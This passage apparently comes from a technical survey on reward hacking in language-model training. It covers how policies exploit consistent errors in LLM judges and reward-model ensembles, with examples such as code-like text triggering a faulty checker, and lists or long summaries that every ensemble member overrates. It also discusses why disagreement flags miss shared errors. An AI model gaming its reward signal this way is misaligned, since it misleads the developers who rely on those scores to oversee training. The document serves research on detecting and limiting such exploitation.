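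Averaging more calls before selecting has the same limitation, because it reduces luck but not bias. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.5% when going from one evaluation to 16, and attributes the diminishing returns partly to biases the evaluations share on harder examples. Selecting on a heavily averaged score leaves few errors caused by luck for a later inconsistency flag to detect.

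The worked example shows how selection on one call differs from training. Suppose a developer calls a yes-or-no judge once on each response and picks one at random from those it accepts. A wrong response gets through in proportion to its share times its *a*, as in ordinary use, so selection doesn't change flag recall for a given question. With the starting mix of 60/30/10, a second call would reject 44% of the wrong responses that pass the first. After training at 1/β = 5, it would reject only 12%.

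Reward models complicate the distinction because their errors can look random across responses yet be fixed for each response. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a simple model in which a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise. Choosing the highest-scoring response then selects partly for noise, as with a noisy judge. But a reward model is deterministic, so scoring the winner again repeats the error. The paper notes that if noise of this kind were the only problem, true quality would keep rising along with the score. In its experiments true quality eventually fell, so either the noise didn't follow the assumed distributions or optimization had selected for errors of another kind.

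Fixed errors can do a lot of damage even when a model passes every ordinary check. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a predictive model that is accurate, stable and well calibrated on past data but has the wrong form where data are sparse. Choosing the option with the best predicted outcome leads to that region, and none of the predicted benefit is real. A judge's blind spot could have the same effect if ordinary responses rarely reach it but optimized ones do.

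### Reinforcement learning with reliable and unreliable errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experimental test of the argument in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models, including Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums of decimal numbers, using a checker that had the correct answers. They then deliberately added errors to the checker. One rule accepted any response containing the word "python", whether or not its answer was correct. Under this rule, the policy learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number. In a later test, Qwen solved 0.6% of problems on a single attempt after training with this rule, compared with 85.6% after training with the correct checker.

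Egashira and colleagues then made the rule less reliable. When it fired 80% of the time, learning was much slower, but the policy no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's performance fell at first, then began to recover after about step 100. When the rule fired 50% of the time, the policy stopped exploiting it, and training went almost as well as with the correct checker.

This fits the group comparison in GRPO and its variants. A correct answer earns 1 every time, so once the policy gets most answers right, a wrong response that earns 1 only half the time falls below the group mean on average. If the checker drew its errors afresh on each call, five calls would usually expose a rule that fired half the time, but never one that always fired, which is the kind the policy exploited. But Egashira and colleagues wrote the rules themselves and didn't test whether inconsistency could flag errors.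 The result was also less clear-cut for two milder rules, where training improved as the errors became less frequent.

Random errors had little effect even when they were common. When the checker accepted a random 50% of wrong answers, Qwen still solved 82.2% of problems and OLMo 87.4%, compared with 85.6% and 93.5% after training with the correct checker. The policy cannot learn to exploit random errors, since every wrong response is equally likely to be accepted. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies and found broadly the same pattern: random errors mostly slow learning, while false accepts that the policy can learn to trigger may cause it to stall or collapse. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also injected random noise, and it states that these experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

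*Which Loopholes Get Found?* studied errors that real judges already had. The judges saw the reference answer to a mathematics problem and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. The researchers collected 14 kinds of degenerate response, none with a worked solution, and measured how often each judge accepted them. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never produced such responses on its own (19 out of 174,760), so the researchers mixed varying amounts of them into its fine-tuning data before training it with GRPO.

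Their measure of risk, exposure, is how often the starting policy produces a pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first one it exploited had the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest false-accept rate came first in only 6 of those runs, and the most frequently produced pattern in only 2. In six further runs with only two patterns added, exposure again predicted which one the policy would exploit first every time. At the start, then, a policy reinforces whichever error brings in rewards fastest, which isn't necessarily the one the judge makes most reliably. The policy can exploit a common pattern with a moderate acceptance rate before a rare one with a high rate.

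Acceptance matters more later in the run. In six runs, the policy began to exploit another pattern after the first, and in all six the judge accepted the later pattern more often. Between the start of the first exploit and the start of the later one, the judge accepted 68% to 100% of responses with the later pattern and 39% to 93% of those with the earlier one. According to *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, once the first pattern fills most of each group, the group's mean acceptance approaches that pattern's rate, so only a pattern the judge accepts more often can still have a positive advantage. The tilting formula predicts this drift towards higher acceptance.

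The study did not measure whether the judges contradicted themselves. Each false-accept rate is the share of 471 problems on which a judge accepted a given pattern. Five of the seven judges ran deterministically, so a 60% rate for one of them reflects differences between problems, not between repeated calls on the same problem. The takeovers are evidence that training moves towards patterns with higher acceptance, but they don't show that stable errors replaced unstable ones on the same problem.

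### What the argument assumes

Optimization can move responses toward stable errors only if such errors exist and the policy can reach them. Reward cannot reinforce a response that the starting policy never produces. In the control runs for *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, which left out the added fine-tuning examples, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps, even though its judge readily accepted several of the patterns. In one run with two added patterns, the judge accepted one on 90% of problems and the other on 61%. The policy exploited the 61% pattern first and stopped producing the 90% pattern, so the 90% pattern never took over.

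An error may also be hard for a policy to learn to trigger. When Egashira and colleagues had their checker accept wrong answers within a certain length range, the false-accept rate mostly stayed below 30% during training. Length was apparently difficult for the policy to control, and the errors delayed learning but didn't stop it.

The formula also treats the judge as fixed. Retraining the judge changes the acceptance probabilities, and so does using gold labels for part of the reward. Egashira and colleagues tried using the correct checker on one step in ten. For the rules that had caused learning to stall, this recovered most of the lost accuracy. Yet in most cases the policy kept triggering the faulty checker's errors, and that checker's false-accept rate still rose to 1. Occasional gold labels can therefore restore much of the policy's accuracy without making the judge better at rejecting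 the remaining wrong answers.

The amount of training also matters. At 1/β = 1 in the worked example, flag recall is still 58%, so a short run or a strong penalty might do little harm. The formula describes the end point for a policy that can adjust the probability of each response separately. A real model may never reach that point, because its shared weights make each update change many responses at once. Gupta and Joshi point out that existing theory covers random judge errors, but not yet response-dependent errors that a policy can exploit under group-relative training such as GRPO.

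Finally, the argument depends on the flag repeating the same kind of call that produced the reward. If training always uses one wording of the judge's prompt, it optimizes responses to be accepted under that wording. A flag based on reworded prompts measures something slightly different, and it loses recall only to the extent that wrong responses that do well under the training prompt also do well under the reworded ones.

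## Reward-model ensembles and their disagreement under optimization

A reward model's scores never contradict one another, so a developer who wants a warning about its errors can compare them with other models' scores. This is usually done with an ensemble of reward models trained on the same preferences but started from different random seeds or different pretrained weights. If the members' scores for a response are far apart, some of them must be wrong, so disagreement could serve as an error flag. Several groups have measured how this disagreement changes when a policy is trained against an ensemble or one of its members. Optimization can favour errors on which the members agree, just as it can favour errors that a single judge makes consistently.

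### Overoptimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, published in 2022 by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, established the experimental design for this research. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and used the gold model only to measure the results.

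The proxy's score kept climbing. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score's change from its starting value:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and a larger β makes the gains disappear sooner. Under the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. Under the other formula, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with N up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, before testing it with N up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

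Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before the gains wore off. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

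The curves also appear without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the proxy's failures outside its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier work often took the proxy as given and did not examine how far its preference data extended from the starting policy. The proxy score keeps rising after the gold score peaks, so proxy scores alone don't reveal when the peak has passed.

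### What disagreement measures

Whether an ensemble would give a warning depends on how much of the error its members have in common. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work this out for scores on a common scale. In the simplest version, each member's score is the response's true quality plus an error, and the error has two independent parts: *c*, which is the same for every member, and *u*, which is the member's own. Both average zero over the responses to a prompt. For an ensemble of J members:

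error variance of the mean score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. Averaging shrinks the members' own errors but leaves the shared error untouched, and the shared error does not appear in the second formula at all. Two ensembles of four show how far apart the two quantities can be:

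| Var(c) | Var(u) | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Every member has a total error variance of 1, so the models are equally accurate individually. The members of the ensemble with shared errors disagree less than half as much, yet the error variance of their mean is almost three times as large. Adding members would help only slightly, because that variance can't fall below 0.6. In this model, the last two columns always add up to one member's total error variance, so when members are equally accurate, the ensemble with more disagreement has the more reliable average.

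Comparing several reward models reveals only the part of their error that they don't share, much as repeated calls to a single judge reveal only the part of its error that varies between calls.

A more sophisticated statistic computed from the same scores would not detect an error that all the models share. Suppose four reward models score a response at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0. The response may really be worth 2, in which case the models are about right, or it may be worth 0, in which case every model overrates it by about 2. The scores, and therefore their variance of 0.005, are the same in both cases.

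Afrin and Shihab prove this using any quantity *h* that varies between responses and averages zero over the responses to a prompt. Adding *h* to each response's true quality and subtracting it from every member's error changes the shared error but leaves every score the same, along with anything calculated from the scores. To estimate the shared error, a developer therefore needs a measure of quality from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors behave.

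### Searching for a high score

Errors that average zero over ordinary responses no longer do so after selection. If a developer draws K responses and keeps the one with the highest mean score, Afrin and Shihab show that the mean score exceeds true quality by an expected amount of at most

√(2v log K)

plus any constant error that applies to every response to that prompt. For normally distributed errors, *v* is the error variance of the mean. With 16 responses, the limit is 1.97 for the ensemble with shared errors and 1.18 for the one without, where 1 is the standard deviation of a single member's error. With 1,000 responses, the limits are 3.11 and 1.86. The actual overstatement can be much smaller, because the formula gives only a ceiling.

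The proof extends to a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the same limit on the errors holds given everything the search has already found. A policy that learns over thousands of steps may well break that condition, and Afrin and Shihab say their result doesn't cover such training in general.

Choosing the response with the highest mean score need not change how much the ensemble members disagree about it. If their errors are normal and the members are interchangeable, the error of the mean is statistically independent of the spread of the members' scores around that mean. Expected disagreement in the first ensemble therefore stays at 0.30 whether there are 16 candidates or 1,000. Disagreement would flag the winner no more often than a response picked at random, although the winner's score exceeds its quality by more as the number of candidates grows.

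Disagreement does rise if the search uses one member's score and the others only check the result. If a single member of the first ensemble selects the best of 16 equally good responses, it overrates the winner by 1.77 standard deviations on average, as in the earlier best-of-16 example. Because the members share 60% of their error variance, the others overrate the winner too, by about 1.06. Their disagreement with the selecting member reflects only the difference of 0.71 and misses the 1.06 they all share.

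### Disagreement during training

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran this comparison on real reward models. They pretrained five versions of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a helpful conversation and writing factually consistent news summaries. On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

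The models' scores diverged once one of them selected the responses. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, its own average score for the selected summaries was 2.21 points higher than for a single sample. The gain was 1.96 points when measured by models that shared its pretraining, and 1.68 points when measured by models with a different pretraining seed. About a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared when a differently pretrained model scored the summaries. The remaining three-quarters could be real improvement or an error that all the models share, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

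Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post from the policy and checked how well pairs of reward models agreed on how to rank them. Agreement fell during training, and it fell most with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining. The policy optimized one model's score, so the result fits the calculation above for selecting on a single member.

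Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, studied a more compact kind of ensemble, in which five reward models share nearly all their parameters. They built it with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the five models' scores while a policy trained against them.

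The uncertainty of a plain LoRA ensemble rose quickly as the KL divergence went from 0 to 50. At a KL divergence of roughly 50 to 100, where the policy was overoptimized, the uncertainty barely distinguished the policy's responses from good ones. A developer monitoring it would have seen most of the increase before the damage and little change during it.

Zhai and colleagues then added a training term that pushes the reward models' additional weights to differ from one another. In this "diverse" ensemble, uncertainty rose more gradually over the whole run. The plain and diverse ensembles performed similarly on ordinary test data. Both were 69.7% accurate on summaries, and on conversations the plain ensemble was 71.0% accurate and the diverse one 72.0%. Their calibration errors were also close. A developer comparing them on this data would have had little reason to expect one to give a much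 better warning than the other.

There is some evidence that a single reward model's uncertainty doesn't rise in step with drift either. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, corrupted summaries by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing words. With moderate corruption, a reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, leaving it overconfident. Its confidence fell enough to match its accuracy only when the text was far from normal. Translating the summaries into French, Spanish or German had a similar effect to moderate corruption. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 14.5 to 20.0 points. Nobody optimized these summaries for a high score, and LeVine and colleagues don't claim that random edits resemble real changes in a model's output.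 Still, a policy in training writes fluent text that differs moderately from the reward model's data, which is closer to the overconfident range than to gibberish.

### Average disagreement and individual errors

Eisenstein et al. and Zhai et al. give good evidence that average disagreement rises as a policy drifts. That rise doesn't show that disagreement is higher on the responses that are wrong, as it must be to flag errors.

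Suppose training raises disagreement by the same amount on every response. A threshold that used to flag 10% of responses might now flag 90% of both correct and incorrect ones. Flag recall would be 90%, but a flagged response would be no more likely to be wrong than an unflagged one. The developer could treat the increase in disagreement as a reason to stop the run and inspect it, but could not use the flag to decide which responses to trust.

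*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tests most directly whether disagreement tracks individual errors. Gleave and Irving built ensembles from a single pretrained model, giving each member a new random final layer and a different random half of the data in its first pass. To know the size of every error, they first trained an "oracle" model on all the human comparisons, then used its predictions to label the data for the ensembles. They then measured the gap between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's for each pair of summaries, and checked whether it was larger when the members disagreed.

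The ensemble's errors tended to be larger where its members disagreed more, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, the best result in the experiment. Gleave and Irving estimate that disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's predictions were well calibrated, meaning its probabilities were about right on average, but its disagreement was a poor guide to particular mistakes.

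A practical test suggested the same thing. Gleave and Irving chose which comparisons to have labelled, favouring those on which the ensemble's members disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, the reward model was no better than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. The researchers suspect that the members are too alike because all were fine-tuned from one pretrained model. All these results come from ordinary summaries, before any policy had trained against the ensemble, so the correlation could be higher or lower after optimization.

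The clearest evidence about optimized responses is a set of failures that Eisenstein and colleagues picked out by hand. A policy trained for helpfulness began to answer with lists. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data, but roughly 50% of the policy's answers when it was trained against any of three of the five ensemble members or against the whole ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and avoided numerical errors by leaving out numbers.

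Each of these habits raised the score from every member, so the members' disagreement gave no useful warning. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to the policy moving far from the ensemble's training data. An ensemble can estimate its uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples in that data, but further away its members may all extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction. Longer responses were slightly better in the preference data, and every model seems to have extrapolated that much longer responses are much better.

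None of these experiments reports flag recall on optimized responses. They report average agreement, correlations on ordinary data and a few shared habits, which are relevant to flag recall but don't determine it.

### Penalizing disagreement

Instead of using disagreement to flag responses afterwards, a developer can build it into the reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining five scores. The first takes the mean and the second takes the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty from the mean, equal to a constant times the variance of the scores. These made-up scores show how the rules differ, with a constant of 0.5:

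| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Bad, one model fooled | 7, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.68 |
| Bad, all models fooled | 2.5, 2.5, 2.6, 2.4, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.50 |

The plain mean ranks the response that one model overrates above the good response. Both conservative rules correct that mistake, but all three rules still give the top rank to the response that every model overrates.

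Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a set-up like OpenAI's, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Their main reward models had 44 million parameters each and differed only in random seed. In half of the experiments, they reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They ran best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. All three rules raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimizing against the mean still led to overoptimization, but using the lowest score or the variance penalty did not.

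In reinforcement learning, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, stopped the remaining decline without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, which lowered its final gold score. On this evidence, ensembles are well worth using, and the variance penalty removes errors that the members don't share.

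Eisenstein and colleagues, who used real human preferences for two of their three tasks, got less favourable results. Their largest reward models chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, and a larger evaluator model compared the choice with a summary from the starting policy. The evaluator preferred the chosen summary in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90.0% with an ensemble whose members did not. That last figure used the mean of the members' scores, and subtracting their standard deviation from the mean lowered it slightly, to 89.5%.

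Reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models was a harder test. On the helpfulness task, reducing the KL weight from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the evaluator's score from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single model. For the ensemble with different pretraining seeds, the score fell from 1.75 to 1.22, so averaging prevented most of the damage. When disagreement was penalized in the same ensemble, the score fell further, from 1.70 to 0.64. In the ensemble with shared pretraining, the penalty raised the score slightly at the lower KL weight, from 0.04 to 0.24. The penalty shows no consistent advantage over the plain mean in these figures.

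Zhai and colleagues had more success with a penalty. When their policy optimized only the mean score of a diverse ensemble, it still clearly overoptimized. When they also penalized the standard deviation of the ensemble's scores, the gold score no longer declined and the members' uncertainty stayed moderate throughout training. The ensemble's own score was lower than without the penalty. The researchers think the policy may have avoided some unusual but good responses along with the bad ones.

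A penalty changes what later disagreement means, because the policy now earns reward for keeping it low. Suppose a starting policy writes the good response from the table 90% of the time, the one that fools a single model 9% of the time and the one that fools all of them 1% of the time. The tilting formula from the previous section gives the mix after training. At 1/β = 2:

| | Wrong responses | Share of them with high disagreement | Error rate among responses with low disagreement |
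|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 90% | 1.1% |
| Trained on the mean | 15.2% | 83% | 2.9% |
| Trained on the mean minus the penalty | 3.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |

The penalty cuts the error rate to a fifth of what training on the mean produces. But a disagreement flag that caught 83% of errors without the penalty catches only 1.5% with it. About 3% of unflagged responses are wrong with or without the penalty. The penalty removes the errors that the flag would have caught, so using both gives a developer hardly more protection than using either one alone.

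After such training, low disagreement is weak evidence that the policy's responses are good. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, it accompanied a good gold score. But disagreement would also stay low if the policy had found a habit that every ensemble member overrates, like the lists and long summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues found. To check the policy afterwards, the developer would need models whose scores weren't used in the reward, and these would help only with errors they don't share with the ensemble.

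*UMM-RM* (2025) describes several later designs that need less compute, including reward models that share everything but their final layer and a method that averages the weights of several reward models into one. Weight averaging can make the score more reliable on unfamiliar responses, but it leaves a single model with a single score, so there is no disagreement to use as a penalty or a flag.

### A 2026 audit of ways to combine scores

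Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of combining judges' scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems with an answer key. A small language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 candidate solutions to each of 320 problems, and five judges from three model families scored them all. The researchers tuned the methods on 200 problems and tested them on the other 120. In the test, each method chose one solution per problem, and the researchers counted how many of the chosen solutions were correct.

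The best single judge chose a correct solution on 9 of the 120 problems (7.5%). Using the plain mean of the judges' scores gave 12 correct choices. Taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement, and weighting the judges by how their errors were correlated each gave 13, and a published method designed to model shared causes of error gave 11. None of the differences from the plain mean was statistically reliable. About 44 problems had at least one correct candidate, so every method failed on most of the problems where it could have chosen a correct solution.

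Choosing solutions by the mean score of all five judges yielded correct ones 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). The mean score also overstated the quality of the chosen solutions by less. As the theory suggests, averaging removed some of the error, and more elaborate rules for combining the scores did not reliably remove more.

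The audit is too small to rule out a useful difference between the rules. The policy was also unusually weak, with only about 3% of its solutions correct, and it supplied candidates for selection but was not trained against the judges. In a separate pilot, Afrin and Shihab trained models with DPO on pairs chosen according to disagreement, but with three training runs they could neither establish nor exclude a benefit.

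They also estimated how much independent information an ensemble contains. Four of their judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones under the formula for correlated judges given earlier. That corresponds to an average error correlation of about 0.56, close to that of the made-up ensemble in which 60% of the error was shared.

For this estimate, Afrin and Shihab had to measure the judges' errors against another learned judge, which also makes mistakes. Most of the research on reward-model ensembles has this weakness. If the reference judge's mistakes are independent of the ensemble's, they look exactly like an error that all the members share, because they make every member appear wrong by the same amount. The true figure would then be higher than 1.5. If the reference judge has the same biases as the ensemble, those biases don't show up as errors, and the ensemble looks better than it is.

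Eisenstein and colleagues ran into the second problem because their main evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it evaluated. When they used a prompted language model not trained on this data, they found more overoptimization in the same policies. Afrin and Shihab tried two reference judges from different model families. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where there was no answer key to show which judge was right.

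## LLM judges as rewards: wrong answers accepted during training

Most tests of reward-model ensembles have to use one learned model to find the errors of others. Math problems with answer keys and programming problems with unit tests avoid this weakness. Researchers have used both to count how many wrong responses a prompted judge accepts, first from an ordinary policy and then after optimization against that judge. In most runs, the false-accept rate rises steeply. The counts don't show how many of these errors a second call to the judge would have exposed, but they do set an upper limit on that number.

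### Self-play on grade-school mathematics

In Zhou's main experiments, the same Qwen3 model is both policy and judge. It writes four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions and scores each answer between 0 and 1. Answers that score at least 0.5 count as accepted, and DPO trains the model to prefer them.

Zhou deliberately made the policy worse at mathematics by requiring it to reply in a fixed format, with a final answer and a short explanation, and by disabling its extended reasoning mode. The restricted 4-billion-parameter model answered about 21% of the GSM8K test questions correctly, while the Qwen3 models got 76% to 88% right with normal reasoning. Before any training, the policy gave so many wrong answers, and the judge accepted so many of them, that about 72% of the test answers the judge accepted were wrong. Many of the answers that DPO reinforced were therefore probably wrong too.

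These are the results for the 4B model on all 1,319 test questions:

| | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that are correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Correct answers the judge accepts | 96.4% | 96.5% |

The first two rows are averages over three training runs, and the last two come from the run that Zhou calls the most conservative. The judge accepted correct answers 31 percentage points more often than wrong ones before training, and 6 points more often afterwards. Over three more rounds of self-play, the judge kept accepting about 90% of answers and accuracy stayed flat.

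Because the policy was also the judge, the judge might have become more lenient as its weights changed. To rule this out, Zhou froze the original model and had it judge answers to a smaller set of 128 questions from before and after training. The frozen judge's false-accept rate still rose from 65% to 89% for the 4B model, from 44% to 93% for the 8B model, and from 60% to 89% for the 14B model. The number of wrong answers barely changed, so the policy had replaced wrong answers that the judge rejected with wrong answers that it accepted.

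A control experiment used the same training method and questions but replaced the judge's verdicts with the answer key. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between the share of answers accepted and the share correct changed by less than one point. DPO alone therefore doesn't explain the rise in acceptance.

That gap depends on the policy's accuracy as well as on the judge:

share accepted − share correct = (1 − accuracy) × false-accept rate − accuracy × share of correct answers rejected

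The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's true accuracy can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the policy reason normally, self-play produced a gap of only 9 to 13 points. In one such run, on a harder variant of GSM8K, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. Because the false-accept rate can be high even when the gap is small, a developer has to look at the wrong answers separately to know whether a flag catches the remaining errors. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where the policy was right 89% of the time, there was no inflation.

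The same self-play recipe doesn't always expose the judge's weaknesses. Zhou repeated the GSM8K experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B, using five random seeds. In three runs, the false-accept rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%, while accuracy stayed at about 24%. Answers in those runs also became much longer, and 40% to 44% of them reached the length limit, compared with 14% before training. In the other two runs, neither acceptance nor the false-accept rate rose. A developer who saw a flag work well in one of these two runs would have learned little about how it would work in the other three.

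### Choosing the best of 16 programs

Zhou also tested selection without training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, and judged them itself. Hidden unit tests determined which programs counted as correct. With one program per problem, the share the judge accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. When the judge chose from all 16, the gap was 58.8 points (95% interval 50.6 to 66.9). The share of chosen programs that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

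This gap is weaker evidence about an inconsistency flag than its size suggests. Zhou's selection rule picks at random among the programs the judge accepts, so a single acceptance out of 16 is enough for a program to be chosen. Suppose every program for a problem is wrong, and a judge that samples its verdicts accepts each with probability 0.1. It will accept at least one of the 16 in 81% of cases, and a second call will reject the chosen program 90% of the time. An inconsistency flag would work very well in that situation. But a judge that consistently accepts certain wrong programs can produce an equally large gap, and the published figures don't distinguish these cases.

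### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

Wang kept the judge separate from the policy and trained the policy with GRPO. The two policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and had first been trained on 2,000 worked GSM8K solutions. The eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Wang ran 12 combinations of policy and judge, two to four times each. An answer counted as accepted if the judge scored it above a fixed threshold, set for each combination so that 80% of correct answers passed before training.

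Across the 12 combinations, the judges accepted 16% to 56% of wrong answers at the start and 47% to 99% between steps 101 and 150. These are the results for the smaller policy, with its accuracy on 200 held-out problems:

| Judge | False-accept rate at the start | Steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 (33% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
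| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less. Across families, size alone didn't reliably predict the final rate, which was 47%, 76% and 89% for the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The starting rate didn't determine the final rate either, since the larger Llama and OLMo judges began at 28% and 27% and finished 13 points apart. Wang looked for measurements that could predict, before training, how far the policy would fool the judge. The best simple one was how well the judge's scores separated right from wrong answers at the start, which had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the outcome. A more complex predictor, chosen on the first eight combinations, did no better when Wang tried it on three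 new judges.

None of the 12 combinations improved average held-out accuracy by more than 3.7 points at any evaluation, which is about one standard error for 200 problems. Wang measured this accuracy with greedy decoding (temperature zero). The accuracy of the answers sampled during training rose in 11 combinations. With the 3B Qwen judge, the larger policy's sampled accuracy rose from 51% to a peak of 74%. At step 50, Wang found that sampled accuracy had gained 23 points, while greedy accuracy had gained only 3.5, which is within the noise. Most of the gain in sampled accuracy came from the policy more often sampling the answers that were already its most likely.

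Training on the answer key with the same recipe raised the larger policy's greedy accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. The smaller policy's lack of improvement may therefore be due as much to the short training run as to the judge.

A false-accept rate could also rise because the policy learns to solve the easier problems. Its remaining wrong answers then come from harder ones, on which the judge may always have been more lenient. Wang checked this with 324 problems that both policies had got wrong in every sample before training. The false-accept rate rose about as much on these problems as it did overall, so a change in which problems the policy failed cannot explain much of the rise.

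The false-accept rate rose quickly under the weaker judges. Under the 1.5B Qwen judge, it took about 20 steps to get halfway from its starting value to 100%. Under the 7B Qwen judge, three of the smaller policy's four runs never got that far, although one of them lasted 250 steps. The policies also moved far from their starting points. When the smaller policy's false-accept rate under the 3B Qwen judge had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point was between 5.0 and 7.3 nats. The idealized policy in the earlier worked example halved flag recall at just 1.2 nats, but it changed only how often it gave each response. A real policy also changes in ways that don't affect the judge, and Wang's runs had no KL penalty to limit how far the policy moved.

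### Fluent mistakes and empty answers

The wrong answers in Wang's runs mostly look like ordinary student work. In the picture-counting example from the introduction, the larger policy, at training step 57, explained each step of its solution in a full sentence and made its only mistake in the last sum. The 7B Qwen judge, the most accurate of the eight, scored the answer 0.82 out of 1.

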